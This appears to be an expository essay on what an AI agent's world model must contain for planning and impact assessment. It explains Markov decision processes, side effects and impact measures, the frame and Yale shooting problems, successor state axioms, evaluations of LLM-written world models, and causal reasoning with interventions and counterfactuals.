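# What an AI agent's world model must contain for planning and impact assessment

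## World models, planning and impact assessment

A world model is a representation of an environment from which an agent, or someone checking the agent, can predict what follows from an action. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model with access to a company's files. Agents need world models for planning, which means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. Designers who want an agent to be careful also need one for impact assessment, which means estimating what an action would change and how much the change matters. Researchers have long disagreed about what the model must contain for these two jobs. Some think a long enough list of facts about the present will do, while others think the model also needs the past, the causes behind the facts, and what things mean to the people who live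 with them.

The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it before acting. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* (2026) explains that without such a model, a living thing could only react, for example by flinching from pain or reaching for food.

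### One term, many systems

The term "world model" now covers much more than Craik had in mind. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, sorts these models by their output. Renderers produce images for people to view. One example is Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. Simulators produce geometry and physics that another program can compute on. Planners produce actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) adds language models, reasoning that text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened as a result, so a network trained to predict text may learn a lot about consequences. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the term from physical surroundings to software, societies of agents with beliefs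 and norms, and scientific experiments.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the term "world model" still has no accepted definition. Proposed definitions exclude some of the best-known products. According to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* (2026), a team from Peking University, the video company Kuaishou and other institutions excludes text-to-video generators because they have no feedback loop with a real environment.

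For planning, a system must predict the effects of actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a plausible predicted future does not show that a robot's model responds faithfully to the robot's actions or helps with any decision. Describing only the present is also not enough. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does not count an object detector, which lists what is in a room and where, as a world model unless it also models change over time.

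*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the remaining, narrower sense. A world model is an approximation, with bounded error, of the function that takes a state and an action and returns the probability of each possible next state. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has used the term this way for decades, and planning and impact assessment require a world model in this sense.

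### A robot, a box and a vase

Researchers usually write such a model as part of a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) has a simple example that shows the parts. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water is in its path.

A Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. A state is everything the model records about the world at one moment. For example, it might specify where the robot is (left, middle or right), where the box is (left, in the robot's arms, or right) and whether the vase is whole or broken, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The actions in this example are walking straight across and walking along the wall. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next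 if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward is a number the designer attaches to each outcome, and the agent should maximize the total. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions.

Suppose the robot stands on the left, holding the box. Walking straight across takes one minute and breaks the vase with probability 0.6, while walking along the wall takes three minutes and avoids the vase. The box arrives either way. The designer awards 10 points for delivery and deducts one point per minute.

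The word "Markov" refers to the Markov property, the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action. This assumption fails easily. If the vase cracks at the first knock and shatters at the second, a model that records only "whole" or "broken" gives the wrong odds, because a vase that someone knocked yesterday still counts as whole but will shatter at the next knock, while an untouched one will only crack. The history, meaning the sequence of states, observations and actions that led to the present, then carries information that the state lacks. In this case, adding a third value, "cracked", is enough to restore the property, and it brings the total to only 27 states.

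Often the agent cannot see the whole state, a condition called partial observability. A robot carrying a large box may not see the vase, and in Mint's example of a robotic shopkeeper, fish is rotting in a broken freezer at the back of the shop while no camera shows it. The agent therefore has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, and revise it as observations arrive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds its account on the partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the Markov decision process to cover this case.

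According to Zhu, an agent can safely forget its history when the environment is fixed and known and the agent observes a state that has the Markov property. If the environment is unknown, history is useful even to an agent that observes the full state. For example, a robot new to a building can see the floor perfectly well, but it learns from its own earlier steps that the floor is slippery.

Engineers can write down the transition probabilities, using physics or the rules of a program, to produce a specified world model that anyone can inspect. Alternatively, a network can learn them from recorded experience. A learned model may be explicit, a separate component that takes a state and an action from a planner and returns a prediction. It may also be implicit, spread through the weights of a network that outputs only actions. Whether agents need models at all was long an open question. The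 roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that agents built on his principle learn implicit models anyway. An implicit model may be accurate, but someone checking the agent's plan cannot read it.

### Reaching the goal, and what else changes

In the room example, going straight across earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and following the wall earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the planner goes straight across. The model correctly gave a 60% chance of the vase breaking, but this didn't affect the choice because the reward has no term for vases. Amodei and colleagues describe the general problem: an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and an agent will then accept major disruption for a tiny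 advantage in the task.

The designer can deduct c points for a broken vase. The straight route is then worth 9 − 0.6c on average, and the robot takes the route along the wall once c exceeds about 3.3. But this penalty protects only the vase. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and they doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption. They suspect this is related to the frame problem, the old difficulty of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged.

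The penalty also works only if the model includes the vase. If the vase is missing from the state, the model predicts the same outcome, "box delivered", for both routes, and no penalty, however large, can distinguish them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) traces side effects, the changes that a task did not require, to gaps in both the objective and the model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The run probably still scored well on floor covered.

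A world model can be good enough for planning but too poor for impact assessment. To plan, an agent has to predict whether an action reaches the goal, so its model can leave out everything irrelevant to the goal. To assess impact, it must predict what else the action changes, relative to some baseline, and judge whether those changes matter. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) accordingly divides impact assessment into a baseline, a measure of difference and a predictive model.

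The baseline is the state with which an action's result is compared. It could be the room before the robot moved, or the room as it would have been had the robot done nothing. The choice changes both the formula and the resulting behaviour. "Doing nothing" must also be defined carefully because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box.

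An impact measure turns the difference into a number, which designers usually subtract from the reward. Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so a measure that counts every change would mostly count changes that matter to no one. Counting only large objects does not help much. Naiff and Goel retell an argument in which an AI's work leaves the Earth very slightly unbalanced, so that after a billion years the planets are well off their present orbits. Killing every human being would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. The measured impact also depends on how the model describes the world. A fan that spins all day is unchanged if the state records "fan on", but constantly changing if the state records the angle of the blades.

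The predictive model supplies the two states to be compared. Naiff and Goel add that only effects the agent can to some degree predict should count. Lifting a finger may disturb the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, and no agent could act if it were held responsible for such effects.

One proposal in their review shows how far facts alone might go. Describe the world by billions of measurable features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness at the poles and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write φᵢ(s) for the value of feature i in state s, s(a) for the state after action a, and s(b) for the baseline state. The impact of a is then the expected value of the largest single deviation:

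impact(a) = E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(s(a)) − φᵢ(s(b)) | ]

In the room example, suppose the only feature is the vase's condition, 1 if whole and 0 if broken, and the baseline is a robot that stands still. The straight route then scores 0.6 and the route along the wall scores 0. People's wishes are not in the formula, but they guide the earlier choice of features, which must be fine enough to register harm and coarse enough to leave out harmless motion.

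### Whether a list of facts is enough

Three statements describe the robot's starting state: the robot is on the left, it holds the box, and the vase is whole. A bare fact-based representation is a set of statements like these, which are true at one moment and include no record of how they came about, what would change them or what they mean to people. Nobody can plan from these three statements alone, because they don't include the effects of walking. Defenders of fact-based representations have always added rules for how facts change. They claim that facts and rules together are enough, because anything relevant that is missing can be added as another fact.

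Some hold that a description of the present state can include any relevant history and meaning. This is a strong claim, but a cracked vase supports it, since the crack is a present trace of past damage. Physics supports it too. World Labs lists velocity among the contents of a state, although a photograph of a ball in flight does not show it, so a fact about motion through time is treated as part of the present. The same method works for any history, at least on paper. If the state is defined as the entire history so far, it contains everything the past could contribute, and the Markov property holds by construction. A purist may object that such a state is no longer a bare description of the present, but defenders can reply that "someone knocked this vase at noon" is as true now as "this vase is blue". On this view, meaning can be added in the same way, with statements such as "the vase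 belongs to the tenant". According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that programs could act as rules for inferring further facts from them.

A practical argument about impact assessment supports the same view. TurnTrout's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) ties impact to what people can still achieve. In a comment on the post, riceissa observed that a change of state seems easier to calculate. An agent that had to measure impact by human values would first need a detailed understanding of those values and of the ontology people use, meaning the objects and properties into which they divide the world. Without that understanding, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes.

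Critics first reply that treating the whole history as the state creates too many states to learn from. With only ten possible observations and five actions, there are about 10³⁵ different histories twenty steps long. The robot will practically never meet the same one twice, so it can't apply what it learns from one history to another unless it has a way to recognise which histories are alike. Providing one requires someone to know that knocks matter and that the colour of the carpet doesn't.

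AI researchers of the 1970s tried to handle this problem of relevance with frames, which are packages of facts about typical situations. Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program then needs a way to recognise which frame applies, which requires another frame, and so on. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* quotes his argument that any program using frames would be caught in "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". He took this as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. If he was right, each added fact requires more facts about when it matters. A robot could know that the vase belongs to the tenant without knowing that the tenant may give it away, or that a visitor's permission does not count.

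Another difficulty is representing causes. Even a long record of safe driving in clear weather does not show how fog would affect safety. According to a University of York page on safe autonomy, safety assurance for vehicles depends on questions such as what happens when visibility deteriorates or sensors degrade, and prediction alone does not answer them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly argues that a model that misses the causal structure may generate plausible futures and still fail as a basis for control. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses cases from the philosophy of science to question whether even a model that represents causes amounts to understanding.

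This disagreement is partly about whether a world model can include certain information and partly about how hard it is to include, and the participants do not always separate the two questions. Mathematically, history can always be added to the state, but it remains open whether a short summary of it exists and whether anyone can find that summary before the agent has to act. Causal knowledge is harder to call a "fact", because P(s′ | s, a) covers actions that the agent may never take, and a list of what is true now does not contain it. Human meaning is the hardest to classify. A database field can store "belongs to the tenant", but it is an open question how much else the model must contain before a planner can use that field sensibly.

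## Planning from a list of facts: the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, called a representation "metaphysically adequate" if the world could have that form, and "epistemologically adequate" if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. A description of the world as a collection of interacting particles is metaphysically adequate, but nobody can use it to record that John is at home.

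McCarthy and Hayes wanted a representation that was adequate in the practical sense. They considered building intelligent machines as "fact manipulators" the best bet, and they designed a logic for the purpose, the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Since no program can describe all of it, the program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The function result(p, a, s) gives the situation that follows when person p carries out action a in situation s. Rules then connect one situation to the next:

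has(p, key, s) and fits(key, safe) and at(p, safe, s) → open(safe, result(p, open the safe with the key, s))

The program chains such rules together until it proves that some sequence of actions reaches its goal, then carries out that sequence. The difficulties came from these rules of change.

### What an action leaves unchanged

One of their examples is a phone call. Person p has a telephone and a phone book, q's number is in the book, and q is at home. Under one rule, p knows a number after looking it up. Under another, if p has a telephone and q is at home, dialling q's number puts them in conversation. A program should be able to prove that p can reach q by looking up the number and dialling it.

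The proof fails because no rule implies that q is still at home, or that p still has a telephone, after p opens the phone book. The premises establish both facts only for the time before that. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact, but they called the addition ad hoc. They used the name "frame problem" for the difficulty of having to state in a logic everything that each action leaves unchanged.

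The number of extra statements grows quickly. McCarthy and Hayes counted one for each pair of an action and a fluent, which makes 2,000 for 20 actions and 100 fluents. In their lecture slides *Actions* (2005), Brachman and Levesque put the number at about twice that, or 4,000, because each pair needs one statement that a true fact stays true and another that a false fact stays false. This is an upper limit, since some actions change some fluents, but most pairs need statements. In their textbook, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003), they point out that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, walks the dog or elects a new Prime Minister, and each of these actions needs its own statement. With 20 actions, adding one more fluent can require another 40 statements.

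McCarthy and Hayes saw two possible solutions. One was to list only what an action changes and assume that everything else stays the same, much as an assignment in a computer program changes one variable and no others. STRIPS, a planning system from the early 1970s, used this approach, and many later planners adopted it. Ray Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, called it the "sleeping dogs" strategy in a debate in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997). He objected that it assumes complete information about the state of the world, and that a robot with complete information would not need sensors.

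The other approach was to let rules hold "normally". McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the phone call, including a torn page, a misprint and a number deliberately inked out, and noted that one could keep inventing more. A program could instead assume that the call will go through unless it knows of a reason why not. Logicians later developed this idea into nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy hoped to solve the frame problem with one of these logics. Under a single rule, a fact would stay true after an event unless it was "abnormal" with respect to that event, and the program would assume as few abnormalities as possible.

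### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried McCarthy's proposal on a very small story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person with it. The program gets four statements:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
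3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person dies, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event is still true after it.

None of the four statements describes any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded during the wait and the shot should kill. But another outcome also fits all four statements and involves just as few changes.

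| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | being alive, at the shot |
| Unintended outcome | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | being loaded, during the wait |

Reasoning backward from the end of the story leads to the unintended outcome. If nothing abnormal happens at the shot, the person survives. Statement 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded at the time of the shot. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which counts as one abnormality. Nobody unloaded the gun, but the four statements don't require a change to have a cause.

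The intended outcome also has one abnormality. An outcome with none is impossible, because the person would then stay alive and the gun would stay loaded until the shot, and statement 3 would produce an abnormality. The rule "assume as little change as possible" therefore allows both outcomes. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every outcome with the fewest abnormalities, so the only conclusion about the person after the shot is that he is alive or dead. An agent using this model to check its plan for harm could not establish that the shot kills.

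Hanks and McDermott found the same ambiguity in two other nonmonotonic logics and in a different notation for time, so the problem was not specific to one formalism. To fix it, Yoav Shoham proposed assuming that abnormalities happen as late as possible. Under this rule, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, because the wait comes before the shot. But the rule depends only on timing, and Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

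The rule also fails when a program reasons from an outcome back to its explanation. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg discuss a "murder mystery" in which someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, and Fred ends up dead. The program doesn't know whether the gun was loaded. A person would infer that it was, but a program that puts abnormalities as late as possible concludes that the gun was empty and that Fred died during the wait.

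Hanks and McDermott concluded that the preference for one outcome over another was the real theory, and that the logic merely restated it. People prefer the intended outcome because they know that bullets kill and that waiting doesn't unload guns, but the program had only the first of these facts.

### Successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave a solution that supplies this knowledge directly. For each fluent, someone lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false. The program then assumes that the list is complete. The result is one formula for each fluent F, called a successor state axiom:

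F is true after action a ↔ a makes F true, or F was true before and a does not make it false

Brachman and Levesque use the fluent "broken" as an example. An object is broken after an action exactly when the action dropped it and it is fragile, the action set off a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it. This implies that talking on the phone breaks nothing, so nobody has to state that separately.

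The Yale story needs two such axioms:

Loaded after a ↔ a is loading, or the gun was loaded before and a is not unloading

Alive after a ↔ alive before, and it is not the case that a is shooting with the gun loaded

Waiting is a different action from unloading, so the gun is still loaded after the wait. The shot therefore kills the person, and the unintended outcome contradicts the axioms. A model with 20 actions and 100 fluents needs 100 successor state axioms, 20 statements of when each action is possible, and the assumption that actions with different names are different actions. Each successor state axiom stays short as long as few actions affect its fluent.

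Successor state axioms are assumed to list every way an action can change a fact. If a thief might unload the gun during the wait, whoever writes the axiom has to anticipate that and include it. The method also requires actions with definite effects, so a coin toss does not fit the form. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that these axioms solve only the representational half of the frame problem, which is writing the knowledge down concisely. They leave the inferential half, which is computing with that knowledge. In a plan with 50 steps and 100 fluents, a program that works forward may have to carry a fact from one step to the next 5,000 times, even though almost nothing has changed.

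Reiter also redefined a situation as the sequence of actions so far, whereas for McCarthy and Hayes it was the state of the universe at an instant. He insisted in the 1997 debate, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." Picking up block A and then block B leads to a different situation from picking up B and then A, even if the room looks the same afterwards. But a successor state axiom predicts only from the action and the fluents just before it, so older history affects the prediction only through facts that are still on the list. Although Reiter's definition seems to concede that a list of present facts is not enough, someone who believes in fact lists can therefore accept his solution without giving anything up, provided that the fluents include every trace of the past that matters.

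By then Hayes himself had turned against the calculus. He argued that the everyday world is not organised as a series of snapshots, and that the approach suited a world in which only the robot moves. Reiter replied that the sequence of actions can include those of other agents, such as a dog that eats the sandwich the robot has been told to fetch. This answers Hayes's objection about who acts, but the robot's designer still has to know about the dog to include its actions.

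### Indirect effects

Suppose a robot is tidying a windowless room with two air ducts, one of which is already blocked. It pushes a box into the corner, covering the other duct, and the room becomes stuffy. The only effect listed in the rule for pushing a box is that the box moves. Deriving an action's indirect effects, such as the covered duct and the stuffy room, is called the ramification problem.

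A designer could add stuffiness to the rule for pushing boxes, but would then have to add it to the rules for dropping blankets, hanging pictures and every other action that can cover a duct. It is simpler to write one general constraint, that the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked, but this brings back the Yale ambiguity. Once the box covers the open duct, the constraint can hold only if the air becomes stuffy or the other duct comes open by itself. Each possibility adds one change, so a program that assumes as little change as possible cannot choose between them.

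People have no trouble choosing, because they know that blocked ducts make air stuffy and that fresh air does not unblock ducts. The constraint leaves out this causal direction, which causal models record. In the 1990s several logicians therefore replaced such constraints with causal laws. In the debate in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, Vladimir Lifschitz described a language called C, whose laws have the form "caused F if G after H", meaning that there is a cause for F to be true if G is true now and H was true just before. Such a law can make blocked ducts a cause of stuffy air without making fresh air a cause of unblocked ducts. It can also describe changes that happen when nobody acts, as in Lifschitz's example of a bank balance of $100 that becomes $100.01 the next day. Not every fact persists by default in C. For example, a guitar string that is sounding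 now will normally soon be silent.

The stuffy air is a side effect of tidying, so research on ramifications was early work on the kind of prediction that impact assessment needs, although it didn't address whether people would mind the side effect. It also exposed a danger in the completeness assumption. If the axiom for stuffiness doesn't mention boxes, a program using Reiter's method will prove that the room stays fresh instead of reporting uncertainty.

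### Dreyfus, Lenat and Brooks

Hubert Dreyfus thought the trouble went deeper than missing statements. He believed that a fact is relevant only within a situation, which people grasp through their purposes and skills before they pick out any facts. In the phone call example, the fact that q got a telephone last week matters only because p is using a printed book. It would be irrelevant if q had just read out the number. If a program needs further facts to know when each fact counts, Dreyfus's regress of frames begins again. Reiter's axioms do not address this objection, because they start from fluents and effects that someone has already judged relevant.

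Others thought that AI had too few facts. McDermott (1987) recounts in *A critique of pure reason* that Hayes had called in 1978 for an all-out effort to formalise common-sense knowledge in logic. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project with a similar aim but on a far larger scale, whose staff wrote millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. Lenat dealt with relevance by sorting the statements into contexts, which he called microtheories. "Dracula is a vampire" holds in a context for fiction, while a context for the real world can include the statement that there are no vampires. The program reasons within a context, so it doesn't have to reconcile the two.

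Rodney Brooks instead built robots without a central model, using layers that connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One of them, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert needed no axiom that a can stays where it is while the robot approaches. After the wait in the Yale story, a robot of this kind would check whether the gun was still loaded.

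Brooks was right that looking is often easier and more reliable than deducing, and an agent that can check as it goes avoids much of the frame problem. But an agent cannot observe the result of an action it has not yet taken. It can inspect the gun to learn that it is loaded, but it needs a model to predict that firing it would kill someone. Impact assessment requires such a model because it has to happen before the shot.

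Lenat was right that much of what early planners lacked was ordinary knowledge that people can write down, and that few statements hold everywhere. Contexts can even include facts that hold only because people accept them, such as who owns the gun. But the program still has to choose a context. When an actor fires a gun on stage, the duke dies in the play but nobody dies in the theatre, unless someone has put a live round in the gun. The right context depends on the details of the case, and Dreyfus had been asking how a program could choose it.

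Dreyfus's argument is strong against rules that people write in advance, but weaker against systems that learn from examples what tends to matter. Given a description of a phone call, a language model can usually identify that the number may be out of date, although nobody gave it a rule about phone books.

### World models written by language models

Some systems use this ability to have a language model turn an ordinary description of a situation into a symbolic world model, which people can inspect and a conventional planner then uses to compute a plan. Some of these models are written in PDDL, a standard planning language that, like STRIPS, lists only what an action changes. Others are written as program code. A Python function that copies the state and changes two variables leaves everything else as it was, so the representational frame problem hardly arises. It remains unclear whether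 the language model has put the right things into the state.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments, 9 simple games and 25 open-ended situations, of which 11 involved things like scarce resources or conflicting authority and 14 depended on local culture. Five language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) wrote 410 world models for the games and open-ended situations. Each world model was a stochastic game, which specifies the players, the states, each player's actions, the transition probabilities and what each player observes.

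The researchers had written their own reference models for the games. Of the 135 generated game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that the program ran and that probabilities added up to one. Only 28 of those 134 matched the reference exactly. The researchers also measured partial agreement over the first three steps of each game with an F1 score, which combines the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces with the share of the generated model that the reference supports. The mean score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

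Most of the errors in the games were additions. One game had two levels of bid, and its description ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four, which grew to 101 states. An addition like this changes which strategies the planner can find. The low scores somewhat overstate the problem, though. The comparison penalises a model for splitting one state into two, even when both versions are reasonable. On some games all five language models diverged from the reference, which suggests that the description allowed several good models of the game. The researchers had also switched off the language models' extended reasoning for the games.

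In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models made the opposite error. Between 77% and 86% of what they included was in the list of expected features, but they covered only 21% to 38% of that list. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with 72% coverage and more unsupported additions. The structure of the valid models shows what kinds of thing went missing:

- **People.** Depending on the situation, the generated models had on average between 30% and 77% of the required number of players.
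- **Chance.** Ten of the eleven models by Claude Opus 5 included uncertain outcomes, against one of eleven by GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Choices.** All eleven models by Claude Opus 5 gave at least one player a choice between actions. Only one of the eleven by GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the other ten left a planner nothing to decide.
- **Later consequences.** None of the eight valid models by Llama 3.3 went beyond a single step. A model of the Yale story with this limit would end when the gun is loaded.

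An impact measure cannot protect a bystander who is missing from the model, just as it could not protect the missing vase. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the gaps affect actual plans, and human reviewers have not yet checked whether each model captures the meaning of its scenario.

In the cultural scenarios, a small change to a scenario was enough to change the generated model. For a scenario about power at work set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world of 8 states in which two steps led from evidence to action. When only the country was changed, to the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. An automated checklist of required and forbidden content barely detected such changes, since naming the country lowered a language model's average score by at most 0.019.

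## Correlation and cause: a maintenance job that seems to prevent failures

Whoever writes the rules for the Yale story already knows that shots kill and that waiting does not unload guns. An agent that has to learn its model usually has only records of what people did and what happened afterwards, and it must work out from them what its own actions would do. Even if those records are complete and accurate, they can lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

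Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, 70% under low load and 30% under high load. Its engineers run a maintenance job that clears out old files on 80% of the low-load servers but only 10% of the high-load ones, because they don't like to disturb busy machines. The job actually raises the chance of failure from 4% to 6% at low load and from 30% to 40% at high load. An AI agent must use the logs to decide whether to run the job on every server.

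| | Servers with the job | Failures | Servers without the job | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 5,600 | 336 (6%) | 1,400 | 56 (4%) |
| High load | 300 | 120 (40%) | 2,700 | 810 (30%) |
| All | 5,900 | 456 (7.7%) | 4,100 | 866 (21.1%) |

In the bottom row, servers with the job fail about a third as often as the others. But 95% of the servers with the job have a low load, compared with 34% of those without it, and low-load servers rarely fail anyway. If the agent runs the job everywhere, the failure rate will be 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 40% = 16.2%. If it runs the job nowhere, the rate will be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%. An agent that relies on the bottom row will therefore run the job everywhere, which causes 440 more failures than stopping it would.

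Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) gives a medical example in which 81.3% of patients on treatment A go into remission, compared with 83.8% on treatment B. Treatment A looks slightly worse because doctors were giving it to the patients with the rarer and more difficult variant of the disease.

The 7.7% in the server logs is still correct, and anyone can use it to predict which servers will fail next month if the engineers keep choosing servers for the job the same way. It misleads the agent because the agent's decision changes which servers get the job.

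### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the server example, arrows run from load to job, from load to failure, and from job to failure. Load is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph plus the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes.

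An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(job) for running the job on every server. To predict the result, delete the arrows that lead into "job" and leave the rest of the network alone. The difference from ordinary conditioning is in the weights given to low and high load:

P(failure | job) = 0.949 × 6% + 0.051 × 40% = 7.7%

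P(failure | do(job)) = 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 40% = 16.2%

The first line uses the mix of loads among servers that got the job, and the second uses the mix among all servers.

If the logs include the load, the agent can do the second calculation, but it also needs to know whether the load affects where the job runs or the job affects the load. Suppose that the job works by sending traffic elsewhere, so that servers have a low load because the job has run. Exactly the same table could result, but running the job everywhere really would bring the failure rate down to 7.7%. The table therefore supports opposite recommendations depending on the direction of cause, and counting more servers would not settle which direction is right. A record of the order of events might, since a load measured before the job started cannot be an effect of the job.

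Defenders of fact-based representations can still add the direction of causation as another statement, much as Reiter wrote the effects of actions into his axioms.

The same distinction applies to the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). A network that learns them from logs estimates how often s′ followed when somebody else chose a, whereas planning requires an estimate of how often s′ would follow if the agent chose a. These frequencies agree if the state includes everything that influenced both the logged choice and the outcome. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent for which they differ. The state of a door determines both the state of a light and the agent's reward. An agent that learns only associations is likely to infer that the light, as well as the door, produces the reward, and to learn a policy based on the assumption that the agent can control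 the light.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose that a low-load server got the job and then failed. Would it have failed without the job? This question is a counterfactual, because it asks what would have happened to the same server in the same circumstances if the engineers had acted differently. The failure rates of 6% and 4% don't answer it. Here are two ways in which 100 low-load servers could produce those rates:

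| | Fail either way | Fail only with the job | Fail only without the job | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 94 |
| Version B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 90 |

In version A, the job causes two of the six failures that follow it. In version B, it causes all six but also prevents four others. Comparing failure rates cannot distinguish the versions, even in a perfect experiment, because no server can be observed both with and without the job.

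Answering the question requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each outcome from its causes and from hidden conditions, such as a worn disk. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the general point that the probabilities of each action's outcomes are not enough to answer counterfactual questions. The model must also specify the hidden random factors and how they connect the outcomes of different actions.

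An agent that plans by comparing average results needs to know only the effects of interventions. The figures of 16.2% and 11.8% are enough to decide against the job in either version and to estimate, for an impact assessment, how much the overall failure rate would rise.

Other impact assessments need counterfactuals. The impact formula in Naiff and Goel's review averages the size of the deviation between the outcome with the action and the baseline outcome. Suppose the only feature is whether a low-load server fails, and the baseline is the same server without the job. The expected deviation is then 0.02 in version A but 0.10 in version B, where the job causes four more failures per 100 servers and prevents four others. The measured impact is five times larger in version B, although the failure rates are identical. Counterfactuals are also needed to decide afterwards whether the agent caused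 a particular failure, and for any baseline defined as what would have happened without the agent.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps performing well after its environment changes must have causal knowledge.

Their setting has environment variables, one decision and a utility, a number that scores the outcome. Someone intervenes on the environment, and the agent learns what the intervention was and chooses a policy without further training. An intervention can fix variables at a value, change each variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, or be a random mixture of such changes. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy.

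The theorem mainly assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable that influences the utility, and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one choice were always best, the agent wouldn't need to know anything about the environment. The theorem also assumes that the variables include all common causes and that the observer knows the utility function.

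Under these assumptions, if the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices alone. The model includes the graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. The result holds for "almost all" environments, but not all, because in a few finely tuned ones a variable can influence the utility without ever changing the average utility.

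The maintenance job violates the first assumption, because it changes whether servers fail. The proof is easier to follow with a different agent, which only decides whether to keep a spare server ready. The agent loses 1 point if it keeps a spare, whether or not there is a failure, and 10 points if there is a failure and it has no spare. Keeping a spare is therefore worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10%.

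An observer can find out what the maintenance job does from this agent's choices. He tells the agent that with probability q the engineers will run the job everywhere, and that otherwise they will install a server that cannot fail. The chance of failure is then q × 16.2%, which passes 10%, the level above which the agent keeps a spare, at q = 0.617. The observer raises q gradually, notes where the agent starts to keep a spare, and divides 10% by that value to recover the 16.2%. He then repeats the test with the engineers running the job nowhere instead of everywhere. The agent now switches at q = 0.847, which gives 11.8%. Failures are more likely with the job than without it, so the observer can conclude that the job causes failures, even though he sees only whether the agent keeps a spare.

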